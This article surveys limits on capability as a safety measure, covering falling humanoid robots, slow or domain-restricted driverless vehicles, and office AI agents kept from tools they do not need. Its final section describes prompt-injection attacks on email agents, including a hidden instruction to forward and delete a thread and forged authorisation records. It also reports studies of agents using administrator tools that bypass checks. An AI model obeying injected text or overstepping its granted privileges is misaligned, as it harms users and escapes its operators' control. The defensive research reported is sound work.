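A falling 70 kg robot releases about 2.3 times as much energy as a 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops the same distance. A shorter robot can release less energy than a lighter, taller one because its centre of mass has less far to fall. The G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, weighs 35 kg but is much shorter than NEO, and it would release less energy than NEO if its centre of mass dropped by less than about 0.69 m. Anything the robot carries adds to the energy of a fall. With a full 25 kg load, NEO weighs nearly as much as an empty Optimus.

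A light robot falls as fast as a heavy one of the same height. If it tips over like a rigid pole of length L, its top end hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 7 m/s for NEO. The effective mass at the top of such a pole is one-third of the total, or 10 kg for NEO. A 10 kg robot arm is allowed to hit a person's chest at no more than 0.54 m/s. To keep the force of NEO's fall within what that limit allows, padding would have to compress by more than 1.5 metres.

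Many real falls would be gentler than this, because a robot can bend its knees or put out a hand. The limit used in the comparison is also a limit for pain, not serious injury. Still, a soft suit a few centimetres thick cannot make it safe for NEO to fall on a toddler. NEO's low mass makes such an accident less severe, but its software still has to keep these accidents rare.

### The lawsuit against Figure

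As heise online points out, the makers of the heavier robots in the table built them for industry, where a robot has to be sturdy. Their weight is therefore not necessarily a sign of careless design, but it becomes a bigger problem when a company brings such a robot into homes, as Figure announced in early 2025 that it would.

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. According to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), Gruendel alleges that Figure 02 produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold in impact tests, more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched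 a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep and narrowly missing an employee.

If the force figure is accurate, relying on a lower speed alone to make the robot safe would make it very slow. In the simple collision model for robot arms, force is proportional to speed, so a robot that hit 20 times too hard would have to move at a twentieth of its speed. A lighter or softer body would let it move somewhat faster than that.

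According to the law firm DDG, the complaint also says that Figure had no formal system for tracking near misses and removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without approval from its safety staff. Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop, and he says the company dropped the certification work. An emergency stop is worth having even if it makes the robot fall, because it can end the robot's flailing. VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired* also reports a claim that Figure "gutted" a safety plan the same month it closed a funding round that the plan had helped secure.

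Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and it calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise and a favourable review only weeks earlier. That supports his account of the dismissal, but the impact-test records are what would settle how hard the robot hits. There appear to be no public reports of a ruling or settlement, so the claims on both sides remain allegations.

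### A standard for robots that balance

Gruendel's complaint comes while humanoids have no safety standard of their own, since standards committees wrote the existing rules for other machines. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 covers industrial arms but not the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, does not apply in factories.

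The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, still under review. After that stage, a draft normally goes to a wider vote of national standards bodies before publication. DIN, the German standards body, opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard in Germany and Europe.

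Even when ISO finishes the standard, it will not cover NEO in a living room. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards such as ISO 13482. The unfinished standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel only an operator controls. A second part, on how to install these robots for particular jobs, is still to come.

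The industrial standard may still influence home robots, because a falling humanoid is the same physical hazard in both places. But a family cannot mark off part of a hallway and train people to stay out of it, as a factory can with the area where a robot might fall, so more of a home robot's safety has to come from the design of its body.

### How much usefulness the soft body costs

The low gearing that lets a robot's finger yield also lets the robot sense what the finger touches, so a yielding hand is safer and, in at least this respect, more useful. When a fingertip presses on a glass, the glass pushes back, and with low gearing that force travels through the tendon to the motor, where the robot can measure it. At gear ratios of 100:1 or 200:1, friction in the gears hides most of the force. 1X says its robot can measure how hard something pushes on each joint in the hand, and that sensors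 in the skin detect when an object starts to slip. With this information, a robot can hold a wine glass firmly enough not to drop it but gently enough not to break it.

The physics behind this is sound, but 1X's claim that the hands match or exceed human performance rests on its own demonstrations. A hand that works in a video may still fail often in an ordinary kitchen. Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that even with good hands, NEO needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. For now, NEO probably fails at more chores because of its software than because of its soft body.

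The design also has drawbacks. A low-friction joint has to keep using power to hold a weight still, whereas friction in a high-ratio gearbox helps hold it in place. NEO runs for about four hours on a charge. Tendons also wear out. 1X rates the drive for 2 million cycles at normal load but only 100,000 at three times that load. A joint that made 300 such heavy movements a day would reach its rated limit in about eleven months, and the robot would then need a repair, which 1X says takes a day.

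A 30 kg robot has less room for batteries and sturdy parts than a 70 kg one, and a heavy door or loaded cart can push it off balance more easily. These drawbacks matter more in a warehouse than in a flat, where most objects weigh only a few kilograms. A limit on mass can therefore be worthwhile in homes but too restrictive in industry.

### Remote operators and the first deliveries

NEO can do only some chores by itself. Oitzman reports that 1X promised that it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For a chore that NEO cannot do, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely so that it learns the chore. 1X calls this Expert Mode and gives laundry as an example. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere, using a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

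A remote human operator may notice a hazard that the robot's model would not detect. Remote operation also lets people outside the home control the robot and see through its cameras. 1X has limited NEO's physical capabilities but given it several wireless connections, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. An intruder who took over the remote link could use the robot's full strength, and its soft covering would not stop them from opening the front door. 1X promises no-go zones in the home and software that blurs people's faces. The zones would limit an intruder only if they also apply when a person is operating the robot remotely.

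Remote operation probably helped 1X sell NEO sooner, because an operator can guide the robot through chores it can't yet do on its own. When the company showed the earlier version, its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expected that a robot able to move safely and do enough chores would be ready between 2027 and 2030. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for delivery in 2026, at $20,000 or $499 a month.

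It is less clear how many robots have reached customers. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* also reported that the first household robots had not yet shipped. On 25 October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. A company that takes deposits can sell robots long before it ships them, so being on sale does not mean that NEO had been delivered.

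In July, 1X said it had made hundreds of the new hands and had the capacity to make 10,000 in 2026, enough for at most 5,000 robots. Even if 1X delivered all 5,000 by the end of that year, few would have spent long in a home, so it will take time to learn how often they fall and whom they hurt.

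## Self-driving vehicles built to be slow or small

Self-driving vehicles have operated in public for far longer than household robots, so we can learn more from what happened to their limits. Developers have built some vehicles that cannot go fast or carry people, and have allowed ordinary cars to drive themselves only in certain places and conditions. They have since loosened many of these limits, sometimes because they had evidence that the software could handle the change and sometimes because the limited vehicle was a poor business.

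### Google's 25 mph prototype

In 2014 Google unveiled a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, which its engineers nicknamed Firefly. It could not exceed 25 mph (40 km/h). *From post-it note to prototype* (2017), published by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, describes the car as a platform for experiments that was never meant for mass production. In October 2015 a Firefly drove Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, through a neighbourhood in Austin, Texas, with no human backup.

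The speed cap was at least as much a legal requirement as a safety precaution. According to Daily Kanban, a car-industry site, the only way to put a car without standard controls on the road was to classify it as a low-speed vehicle. Vehicles in that class are exempt from the strict federal safety standards for full-speed cars but are limited to 25 mph. The low speed also made the car a nuisance to other traffic. Digital Trends reported that police once pulled one over for going too slowly.

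Waymo retired its 50 Fireflies in June 2017, according to WRAL TechWire (2017), and moved to a fleet of 600 Chrysler Pacifica minivans that could travel at full speed. The company said mass-produced vehicles would bring the technology to more people sooner and had the comforts passengers expect. It also mentioned better sensors and a new computer, but it gave no crash or test results showing that the software was ready for higher speeds. The decision looks mainly commercial and partly technical, since faster vehicles also allowed more realistic tests. Waymo had three more years to test the software before it opened a driverless service to the public in 2020.

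### What a lower speed prevents

A car at 40 mph has 2.56 times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. It also needs much more room to stop. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead, a car travelling at 25 mph that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops with more than five metres to spare. The same car travelling at 40 mph would still be moving at almost 29 mph when it reached the child.

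Researchers estimate a pedestrian's risk of death by fitting a curve to records of real crashes. Rosén and Sander, in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed* (2009), used German crashes in which the front of a car hit an adult. Their curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090v))

where P is the probability of death and v is the impact speed in km/h. Brian Tefft's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011) used American crashes from the 1990s. Tefft put the average risk of death at 10% for an impact at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. The last row of the table interpolates between those points.

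| | 25 mph | 40 mph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy of a 2,000 kg car | 125 kJ | 320 kJ | 2.6 |
| Stopping distance, with the assumptions above | 14.5 m | 31.8 m | 2.2 |
| Pedestrian's risk of death, Rosén and Sander | 3.6% | 25% | 6.8 |
| Pedestrian's risk of death, Tefft | About 12% | About 45% | 3.6 |

The two curves show different levels of risk, partly because the crashes Tefft studied were older and included vans and light trucks. In both, risk rises faster than kinetic energy over this range. Both curves are averages, and risk varies widely between people. Tefft found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

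Both curves apply only once a collision has happened, so they leave out the collisions a slower car avoids. A speed cap therefore reduces both the number of harmful incidents and the average damage per incident.

Crash reports from self-driving vehicles fit this pattern. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 18% of crashes on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, 29% on roads with limits of 30 to 45 mph, and 44% on faster roads, although that last group contained only 16 crashes.

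Making a car lighter protects a pedestrian much less than slowing it down. In the collision model used for robot arms, the impact energy depends on the reduced mass μ, which is 72 kg for a 75 kg pedestrian and a 2,000 kg car. Halving the car's mass lowers μ to 70 kg and so cuts the energy by only about 3.5%, whereas slowing from 40 to 25 mph cuts it by 61%. A lighter car does help the people in any other vehicle it hits.

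### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro, a Californian company, built small, slow driverless vehicles to deliver groceries and takeaway meals. They carried no passengers, so a crash could not injure anyone inside.

In February 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, granted its first exemption for an autonomous vehicle, excusing Nuro's R2 from rules on mirrors and the windscreen and from part of the rear-visibility standard. The US transport secretary, Elaine Chao, said in NHTSA's announcement that features such as mirrors and a windscreen "no longer make sense" on a vehicle without a driver. The exemption covered up to 5,000 vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. DOT green lights Nuro with first ever autonomous vehicle exemption*. It did not change the R2's maximum speed, which Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA grants Nuro petition for temporary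 exemption* (2020) gives as 25 mph, the same as Firefly's.

Nuro gave up on its own vehicle four years later. In September 2024 it announced that it would license its software to carmakers and ride-hailing companies, and it scrapped a deal with the Chinese manufacturer BYD to mass-produce the next model. Hope (2024) reported in *Self-Driving Tech Startup to License System to Automakers* that two rounds of job cuts had by then affected hundreds of people at Nuro. Andrew Chapin, the company's chief operating officer, told WardsAuto that the "cost and availability of capital" had forced companies like Nuro to concentrate on what they did best.

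Chapin also said that machine learning had greatly improved the software. That autumn Nuro announced that its test vehicles would drive at up to 35 mph and at night. The company said it had covered more than a million autonomous miles without causing an accident. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. If the drivers caused half of those crashes, an average driver would have about a 13% chance of causing none in a million miles.

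Nuro seems to have ended its old plan for financial reasons, although better software made the new one possible. Full-size cars also offered a much larger market. *Nuro Vehicle and Licensing Strategy*, from the investment-research site Sacra, says Uber planned in 2025 to deploy at least 20,000 Lucid cars with Nuro's software over six years, four times as many vehicles as the exemption had allowed.

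### Pavement robots

Most pavement delivery robots have stayed near walking pace. Starship Technologies' six-wheeled robots weigh about 35 kg and travel at up to about 4 mph. In the same collision model, a robot hitting a 75 kg pedestrian at that speed puts about 38 joules into the impact, compared with about 4,500 for a 2,000 kg car at 25 mph. The robot could still trip somebody or block a wheelchair.

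These robots lose relatively little by being slow. A half-mile delivery takes seven and a half minutes at 4 mph, and doubling the speed would save less than four. Pavements also have no lane for faster traffic, so a robot that could do 15 mph would often have to slow to walking pace behind pedestrians. These are probably the main reasons the limit has lasted, though it isn't universal. Serve Robotics advertised a top speed of 11 mph for the robot it introduced in 2024. At that speed, the robot would have more than seven times the kinetic energy it has at 4 mph.

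### Limiting where and when a car may drive

After Waymo gave up its slow car, it still controlled where its faster ones went. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, which can include particular districts, types of road, weather and times of day. Waymo's taxis are rated "Level 4" on a scale from the standards body SAE International, which means they need no human driver as long as they stay within their domain.

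In January 2025, Waymo had about 100 taxis in Los Angeles and confined them to 79 square miles. Until then, it had also programmed them to avoid freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

A developer can loosen this sort of limit one district or road type at a time, much as regulators have done with AI systems that prescribe medicines. It can also restore the limit with a software update, without building a new vehicle. But the car remains physically capable of leaving its domain. No software error could have made Firefly reach 60 mph, whereas a Waymo taxi can end up somewhere it should not be if its map is out of date or it misreads a sign.

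According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo first let the public hail its driverless cars in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then started a small service in Austin in 2024. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Many more people could use the service as its domain grew, but Waymo also collected the crash data needed to judge the expansion.

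### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on roads other than freeways with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
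| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. The human rates come from police records and official mileage estimates, which Waymo weights towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The choice of comparison matters a great deal because the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

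Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%. The serious-injury figure is based on fewer events, roughly three crashes compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

The independent IIHS study covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, and its human crash rates also exclude freeways. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The totals depend on the researchers' judgement about which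 crashes a person would have reported, and they counted only 64 such Waymo crashes.

Some of the advantage may come from the restricted domain rather than the software. Nearly half of those 64 crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo did a larger share of its driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage figures for each speed limit, so they could not measure the effect. Waymo's own figures are weighted by location, which should remove some of the effect but not necessarily all of it.

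Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the concern that empty cars explain the result. But empty miles also reduce the benefit per passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If Waymo drives two miles for each passenger mile, the injury rate per passenger mile doubles to 1.34, which is still about 64% below the rate for people who drive themselves.

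Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles of city streets, so one or two fatal crashes would change the comparison considerably.

Despite these weaknesses, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. If a limit keeps Waymo out of a district with similar streets, many people there will drive themselves and will probably crash more often. The limit would therefore reduce safety as well as convenience. This argument doesn't extend to freeways, because neither comparison includes them.

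### Freeways opened and closed again

Waymo began offering freeway rides to some members of the public in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. Employees and their guests had been taking such rides for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo still requires driverless testing before it opens freeway rides to the public. In August 2026 it called this testing the final step before public freeway rides in Dallas.

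Waymo also had a clear commercial motive for removing this limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025) said freeway access would help Waymo compete with taxis and ride-hailing companies. A taxi that has to avoid freeways is slow on long trips, including many airport runs. Waymo based the decision partly on evidence, but outsiders could not easily check it. The company's public comparison with human drivers still had no freeway results in the data to June 2026, because it had driven too few freeway miles.

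Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several of its taxis drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). One passenger wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, and in late July it returned to freeways with software meant to handle closures better.

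This was a failure of the restricted domain itself. A map can keep a car off every freeway, but roadworks move from night to night, so the car has to recognise the edge of the permitted area from signs and cones. Mistakes are also more dangerous at freeway speed. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. On Rosén and Sander's curve, a pedestrian hit at 65 mph has about a 92% risk of death, although few of the crashes the curve is based on were that fast. The people on foot in a work zone are mostly road workers, who have little room to get out of the way.

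In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the United States. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas.

The authorities and Waymo restored this limit because of evidence, and they could do so quickly because the taxis could keep working on city streets. Nuro had no such intermediate step when its small vehicle became too expensive to build. Reopening the freeways should depend on how the cars handle closed ramps and moving work zones. Millions more miles on open road would reveal little about this, since a car can drive them without encountering either.

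## Office agents denied the tools they do not need

An office agent can be limited to a list of tools, and ordinary software can check every action against that list, whereas a self-driving car can fail to recognise the edge of its permitted area. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises an email for its user. The agent has to find and read the message, but it does not need tools that send, forward or delete mail.

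### How an attack fails when the tool is missing

To forward an email, a language model writes a request that names a tool and supplies details such as the recipient's address, and a separate program carries out the request. Suppose an attacker has hidden a line in a budget email that tells the agent to forward the thread to an outside address and then delete it.

When the agent opens the email, the hidden line reaches the model with the rest of the text. If the line fools the model, the model writes a request to forward the thread. If the agent has a full set of mail tools, the program runs the request and the thread leaves the company. If the agent can only search and read, the program has no forwarding tool to run, so it returns an error and the model can go back to writing the summary.

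This works only if the program refuses every tool outside the list. If the program hid the forwarding tool from the model but still ran it on request, an attacker could name the tool in the email to get the model to call it.

### AgentDojo and its tool filter

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this idea, using a benchmark of the same name that simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The benchmark has 74 tools, 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as stealing a security code. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code checks the final state of the mailbox or bank account, because the injected text might mislead a model acting as judge too.

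The tool filter has the model pick the tools it will need from the full list, based on the user's request. Software removes the rest before the agent reads any outside text. With GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases with the filter and in about half without it (the paper gives both 47.7% and 57.7%). Under attack, GPT-4o completed 56% of the users' tasks with the filter and 50% without it, probably because fewer attacks diverted it.

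The filter works well because most tasks only require reading, while the attacker usually needs to send or change something. In 17% of the cases, however, the tools the task needs are also enough for the attack. If attacks worked as often in those cases as they did without the filter, 8% to 10% of all attacks would succeed, which is close to the measured 7.5%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded therefore probably used tools the task needed.

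The filter also works poorly when nobody can list the tools in advance, for instance because the agent has to read one document to find out what to do next. Debenedetti and colleagues add that in long sessions, an attacker could inject an instruction for the agent to wait until a later task makes the desired tool available.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models from six providers on it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) reduced attack success to zero, or the lowest possible rate, on AgentDojo and three similar benchmarks with a simple filter between the agent and its tools. But they also found flawed metrics, bugs and weak attacks in such benchmarks, so a defence that does well on them could do worse against a determined attacker.

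### Rules for each use of a tool

A tool filter either allows a tool or removes it, so an agent that has to post one message to its own user on Slack gets a tool that can message anybody. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with finer control, using rules that cover both the tool and the details of each request.

In one Progent example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. Before the agent reads anything, a language model writes an initial set of rules that allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for this. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that Slack messages can go only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox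 to an attacker. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the request, and the agent then posts the summary.

The difficulty is that the model updating the rules reads the same hostile emails as the agent. Progent handles this by comparing the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of tool requests that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update needs approval if it allows anything that the old policy blocked. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies to check this. A hostile email may still persuade the model to propose a looser rule, but someone must approve that rule before it takes effect.

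In its May 2026 version, Progent reduced the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. These figures are for GPT-4o with software that automatically approved every proposed loosening of the rules, so they mostly reflect how well the model wrote the rules. The first set of rules, without updates, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and each proposed loosening, no attack succeeded.

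Only 6% of the updates needed a decision, so that person had fairly little to do, although reviewers in an experiment are probably more careful than busy office workers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related concern, that hostile text could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The approval step addresses this well only if somebody is prepared to refuse.

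The benefit of such rules also depends on the model. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% of the time with it, so Progent prevented about 63 successful attacks per thousand attempts, compared with 389 for GPT-4o. That is still worthwhile if the rules barely reduce the work the agent completes, but it would justify much less inconvenience than the reduction seen with GPT-4o.

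### Showing risky tools only after authorisation

Iyer and Babu published a stricter method, risk-aware causal gating, in June 2026. It labels a tool low risk if it only reads, medium risk if it makes reversible changes, and high risk if it sends, deletes, shares or pays. The software shows the agent a medium- or high-risk tool only if the tool is the next step on a route to the user's goal and the required authorisation is on record.

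If a user wants to reply to Dana's budget email, the agent must search for the email, read it, write a draft and send it. The software hides the sending tool until it has a record that the recipient is confirmed. If the user only wants a summary, the tool never appears, because summarizing an email doesn't involve sending one.

Often there are several routes to a goal, and the software picks the one with the lowest score:

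score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk step adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk step adds 1 and a high-risk step adds 4. Suppose a task has a one-step, high-risk shortcut and a four-step route that uses only low-risk tools. The shortcut scores 1 + 4λ and the safe route scores 4, and the lower score is better. If λ is 0.5, the shortcut scores 3 and beats the safe route. If λ is 2, it scores 9 and loses. A low-risk route beats a high-risk shortcut when λ is greater than the number of extra steps divided by 4. No route in Iyer and Babu's benchmark has more than six steps, so the safe route is at most five steps longer and wins with any λ above 1.25.

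They first tested the method with a scripted agent that obeys every injected instruction if it can see the tool.

| What the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools (about 100) | 26 | 100% | 100% | 29,875 |
| Ten tools that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% | 100% | 3,414 |
| Every tool that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% | 100% | 2,464 |
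| The next tool needed, whatever its risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% | 1,252 |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% | 1,241 |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% | 1,350 |

Removing tools is not enough if the ones an attack needs remain. The method in the keyword row hid 90% of the tools but stopped none of the attacks, because a request about email matches a tool for sending email.

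In this benchmark, the agent completed fewer tasks when λ was low. With λ at 0.5, the software chose the risky shortcut in about 20 of the 182 tasks, the authorisation rule blocked it, and the task failed. The rule applies whatever the value of λ, so no attack succeeded at any setting tested.

Iyer and Babu then ran 240 attacks on each of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. When the software showed the next tool regardless of its risk, every model made the dangerous request in 25% of the attacks. With risk-aware gating, no model made it, and all seven still completed every task that needed an authorised risky action. Gating used about 17% more tokens per task, mainly for the extra confirmation steps.

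The seven identical results are less impressive than they look, because exactly 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, which accounts for the 25%. Where it could, the software also forced the models to pick a tool at each step, so they may have had little chance to refuse. The experiment confirms that a model cannot use a tool it does not have, but it is weak evidence about attacks in a real office. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, the risk labels and the attacks themselves, and have not yet tested the method on AgentDojo.

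The protection failed when the injected text could write the authorisation into the software's records. In another 240 attacks under this condition, the success rate rose from zero back to 25%. An email that claims "the recipient is confirmed" must therefore never count as confirmation, which only the user or a trusted check should be able to supply.

Even a genuine authorisation can be too easy to get. In the benchmark, reading an email marks its deletion as approved, whereas most offices would want the agent to ask the user first.

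### What agents do with spare privileges

Many agents have no such controls and keep every tool that their owner connected. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, tested such agents under attack. They connected four models to 122 working tools for email, files, cloud servers, databases and other services in an isolated, resettable environment. A language model wrote the attacks and gave each one a plausible reason.

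The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose each tool after seeing the previous result, and 79.05% of the time when it wrote a complete plan first. Planning lowered the success rate for three of the models, including GPT-5, whose rate fell from 90.2% to 71.2%. The rate for DeepSeek-v3 rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.8%. The plan was only guidance, so an agent could depart from it after reading hostile text. The CaMeL system prevents this by making the plan binding.

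These rates are for carefully crafted attacks on agents without added defences, so they are closer to a worst case than to an everyday risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that planning may make an agent less able to handle surprises, but they did not measure how many more tasks it would fail as a result.

Agents also use excessive privileges when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios in which an agent has six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three of the tools have modest privileges and three are more powerful than necessary. The first call to each modest tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call works.

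In one scenario, a user wanted to enrol a student in a biology course. The model Qwen3-4B tried the advisers' enrolment tool, which was briefly unavailable. Instead of trying again, it switched to an administrator's tool that skips the enrolment checks.

Six of the eleven models in the main test used a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this behavior much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 more after trying one modest tool and in another 35 after trying two.

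### Comparing instructions, training and removal

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop it from using privileges it does not need. Yang and colleagues tested an existing safety-training method on two small models. Both became much less willing to carry out harmful requests, but the rate of unnecessary privilege use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This is understandable, since enrolling a student is not a harmful request and refusing it would not help.

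Training aimed at the problem itself works better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of agents that retried modest tools, then rewarded the models for finishing tasks without powerful ones. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The model lost little capability. Its score on a mathematics test fell from 95.95% to 95.00%, and its general knowledge score barely changed. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, lost about three points on a test of choosing tools.

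Instructing a model takes much less work than training it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios in October with eight models. In some runs they instructed the model to use the least privilege necessary and to retry before moving to a stronger tool. In others they added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and in some they did both. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, show the pattern well.

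| Qwen3.5-397B | Used a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the figure in the first column but hardly changed the second. The model tried each modest tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful one. The instruction made it more likely to retry. Combining the two worked best, though it lowered the share of tasks completed by about 5.5 percentage points. For most of the models, labels alone delayed the use of powerful tools more than they prevented it.

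The effect came from the labels' content. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the labels with notes on each tool's response time, early use of powerful tools did not fall significantly for any model. But labels can confuse a weak model. Llama-3.1-8B completed 82% of the tasks without them and only 45% with them, largely because it more often called tools that did not exist, in 296 of the 544 scenarios instead of 96.

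For Qwen3-8B, the instruction and labels together cut early use of powerful tools from 56.6% to 16.2%, a larger fall than Yang and colleagues got from training. The two studies ran the model differently, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest trying the instruction and labels before training. Even with both, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool at some point in 63.4% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that making privilege visible is "a cheap complement to enforcement rather than a substitute".

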